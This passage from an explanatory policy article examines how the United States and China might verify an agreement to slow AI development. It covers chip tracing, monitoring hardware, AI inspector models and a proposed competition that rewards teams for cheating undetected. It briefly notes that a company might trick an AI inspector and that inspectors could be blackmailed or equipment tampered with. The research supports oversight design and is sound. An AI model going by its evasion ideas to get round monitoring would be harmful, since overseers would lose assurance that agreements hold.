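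The report assumes, pessimistically, that companies can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve rapidly, that armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones, but its inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

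Even so, Harack and colleagues think five years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable, which they are not today. They rate a system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies only as "maybe" after the same five years. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify, because the devices move around and armed forces want to keep their workings secret. The understanding on military AI that Treasury Secretary Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit is therefore among the hardest to check.

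Five years after the report's publication is the middle of 2030. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. If they are right, countries would have to rely on cruder methods during the most dangerous period. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could begin visiting data centres immediately if governments let them in. Inspectors could confirm where the chips were, but not how a company was using them.

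Crude checking methods also favour crude agreements, because it is easier to see that a data centre has shut down than that it is doing only permitted research. IFP warns that without better technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

These two reports are not fully independent, so their optimism carries less weight. Miles Brundage is an author of both, and the field is very small. Baker and colleagues' report is also a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

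### Building and attacking prototypes

The think tank IFP wants the US government's AI testing agency to get the technology built by leading a consortium with AI companies, chip designers, cloud providers and philanthropists. The consortium would decide what it needs to verify and by when, pay research teams, and give them access to advanced hardware.

It would also build a pilot data centre to show whether the parts work together at an acceptable cost. The monitoring could combine power meters, features built into chips, repeated samples of a company's work, and AI inspectors. An AI inspector would be a trusted model that examines confidential material, gives a minimal answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and then has its memory wiped. IFP acknowledges that a company might trick such a model, so it wants several methods whose results can be compared.

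The most useful part of the plan may be a competition. Each team would run real AI work on a small group of chips and make mock agreements with the others, such as to use finished models but train no new ones. Prizes would go to teams that cheated without being caught and to teams that proved another had cheated. The results would give rough estimates of the chance of detection and the false alarm rate, which the earlier calculation depends on. The competition would probably overstate the chance of detection, because a real government could blackmail an inspector or tamper with equipment at the factory.

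The early stages would be cheap by industry standards. A full rack of advanced AI hardware can cost more than $3 million, and a good cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. For comparison, IFP cites RAND's estimate of $37–50 million for a small data centre that could protect model weights from theft, and $277–345 million for a larger one. IFP would keep the prototyping cluster separate from such a data centre, because monitoring equipment can give attackers another way in.

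IFP wants the US government involved from the start, partly to bring in the leading companies. It admits that this could make other countries trust the technology less, but accepts the risk for the sake of speed. The risk is considerable, since Beijing is unlikely to rely on monitoring equipment that American agencies helped design unless its own engineers can take it apart. Chinese participation in the competition would help, and IFP's proposal allows teams from national AI institutes.

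### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed plan for an agreement is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

*Introducing Plan A*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains how the two countries would check each other:

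1. They take control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They trace existing chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC. The planners estimate that this would find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country can send auditors to inspect the other's.
4. They install equipment to monitor what the chips are doing.

Each government would still regulate its own companies. The plan would require companies to publish their research ideas, but not their model weights or customer data. Each country could then see what the other had discovered, and inspectors would have fewer secrets to steal.

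Alexander says the monitoring equipment could be ready in one to two years. He has recommended grants to organisations developing it, so he knows the field but also has some stake in its success. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the initial cost of verification hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars. That is less than an eighth of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it listed its shares. Countries would lose more by slowing down, because they would give up income and military advantage.

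### Spying and surveillance

Inspectors who can confirm what a company is doing may also learn how to copy it. A verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention failed partly because American drug companies resisted inspection, and AI companies have at least as much to keep secret. METR's evaluators have desks at Anthropic, but the company would almost certainly not give Chinese officials the same access.

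The designs address this objection by limiting what information leaves the building. A program that reports only "pass" or "fail" cannot leak a model's weights if the hardware is secure, but hardware security is currently the weak point. Countries could begin by sharing less sensitive information, such as the location of data centres and the number of chips in them. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could have helped an enemy choose its targets.

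A monitoring system could also give governments too much power over their own citizens. Officials might use it to watch political opponents, favour certain companies or shut down computers for reasons unrelated to safety. Baker and colleagues propose that the system cover only operations with thousands of chips, and that several parties have to approve any use of it to enforce rules. They also caution that better lie detectors, which could make interviews more reliable, would be open to abuse.

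*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies to critics of Plan A by comparing rules on AI chips with existing rules on controlled drugs. The comparison is fair as long as the rules apply only to large data centres, which few organisations own. It would be less convincing if efficient software made small computers dangerous, because governments would then have to watch many more people or accept that the agreement no longer worked.

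### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Finding 98.5% of existing chips could still leave enough for a serious secret project. If there were 10 million advanced chips in the world, the remaining 1.5% would be 150,000. In early 2025, frontier companies were already close to using hundreds of thousands of chips. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and says that members of its team had different intuitions about them.

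A government would still have to gather the missing chips, power them and find staff who would keep quiet. Satellites could spot large buildings and heat, and a single defector could expose the project. The hidden chips would also become outdated if the agreement controlled the supply of new ones. These obstacles make a large secret project risky, but they would do less to deter a government that needed only a few months.

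An agreement between the United States and China would also have to cover data centres in other countries. IFP notes that developers from both countries use large amounts of computing power abroad. The White House has claimed that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. The host countries would have to admit inspectors too, or at least report who was renting the chips.

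Better algorithms are a more serious problem because they could make a small hidden site sufficient. In the online discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic wanted to restrict the publication of AI research and station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant replied that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient algorithm and could use it secretly. Publishing the algorithm would be no safer, since anyone with enough chips could run it.

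Defenders of Plan A argue that such a discovery is unlikely without a great deal of computing power. One of them guessed in an online discussion that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that guess is right, controlling large data centres would also slow the search for better algorithms. Even then, the remaining 10% might include such a discovery.

### Who keeps the lead

Verification can show whether two countries are keeping an agreement, but they first have to agree on its terms. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A avoids the hardest part of the negotiation. The plan gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably reject. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American lead as a way of containing China.

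A frozen lead also makes verification harder. Suppose, with L still at 100, that the leader would win 70% of the time if both states were careful. The other state gets 27.4 by complying. Suppose also that cheating would raise its chance of winning from 30% to 80%. It would then get 49.4 if undetected, and 1.4 if detection led to a race in which its chance was 30% again. To deter cheating, inspectors would therefore need a 46% chance of catching it, compared with 26% in the equal case.

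The plan's supporters concede part of this in a reply in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*. They say that if China caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, it would have less reason to want an agreement, but the United States would have more. They also argue that openness about research would be an improvement even if countries had to settle other disputes case by case. This is a reasonable defence of openness, but it does not explain why the leader would accept an agreement before losing its lead.

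The bargain might be easier to strike if the laggard received something other than a chance to overtake the leader. The leader could share medical or commercial uses of AI, or relax some export controls in return for inspections. Baker and colleagues note that monitoring how buyers use American chips could allow sales that Washington now forbids. China would gain computing power and the United States some assurance about its use, though Washington would still have to believe that the monitoring worked.

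### What governments have paid for

Governments have good reason to fund verification now if they want a limit on AI development to be possible later, and would have less reason if they intended only to talk. IFP says that no organisation yet has a mandate to make sure verification technology is ready in time, and that by some optimistic estimates barely 50 people in the world are working on it.

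The public steps so far are small. Britain's AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, on a trial of confidential computing for AI safety tests. The trial shows that an outside body can test a model without seeing all of a company's secrets, though Anthropic had no reason to attack the system as a hostile state would. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief on verification by the United Nations Scientific Advisory Board, which explains the idea but provides no funding to build it.

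In the United States, IFP has asked for at least $84 million a year for the AI testing agency, whose budget is about $10 million. It also wants new research programmes at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The US government has funded verification as a matter of national security before. DARPA's predecessor ran Project Vela, which developed ways to check whether the Soviet Union was obeying the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests.

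Project Vela also shows why spending on verification does not show that a state is willing to accept limits. Even a state that planned to cheat would want to know whether its rival was cheating. The same caution applies to intelligence on foreign data centres and to the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require advanced chips to confirm their location. The bill's technology could help to verify an agreement, but its main purpose is to prevent smuggling to China, so support for it does not mean that Washington would accept limits.

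Funding equipment that would open a country's own data centres to a rival is much better evidence that its government intends to keep an agreement, since a government that planned to break one would not want the equipment to work. The United States and China could each choose one unimportant data centre, install the same monitoring devices and let the other side's engineers try to defeat them. IFP suggests that the two countries use their AI dialogue to discuss which technologies they would accept and whether to inspect each other directly or use a third party. That discussion would not commit either country to slowing down, so fear of losing the race would not easily explain a refusal to have it.

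The low public spending does not yet prove bad faith. Large-scale AI became a major policy concern only in 2023, and detailed designs for verifying agreements are newer. Governments may also have classified programmes. But the United States cannot blame a lack of money for long. The NSF has allocated $1.5 billion over ten years to its X-Labs initiative for difficult technical problems, and IFP points out that the agency could use this money to fund verification research without asking Congress for more.
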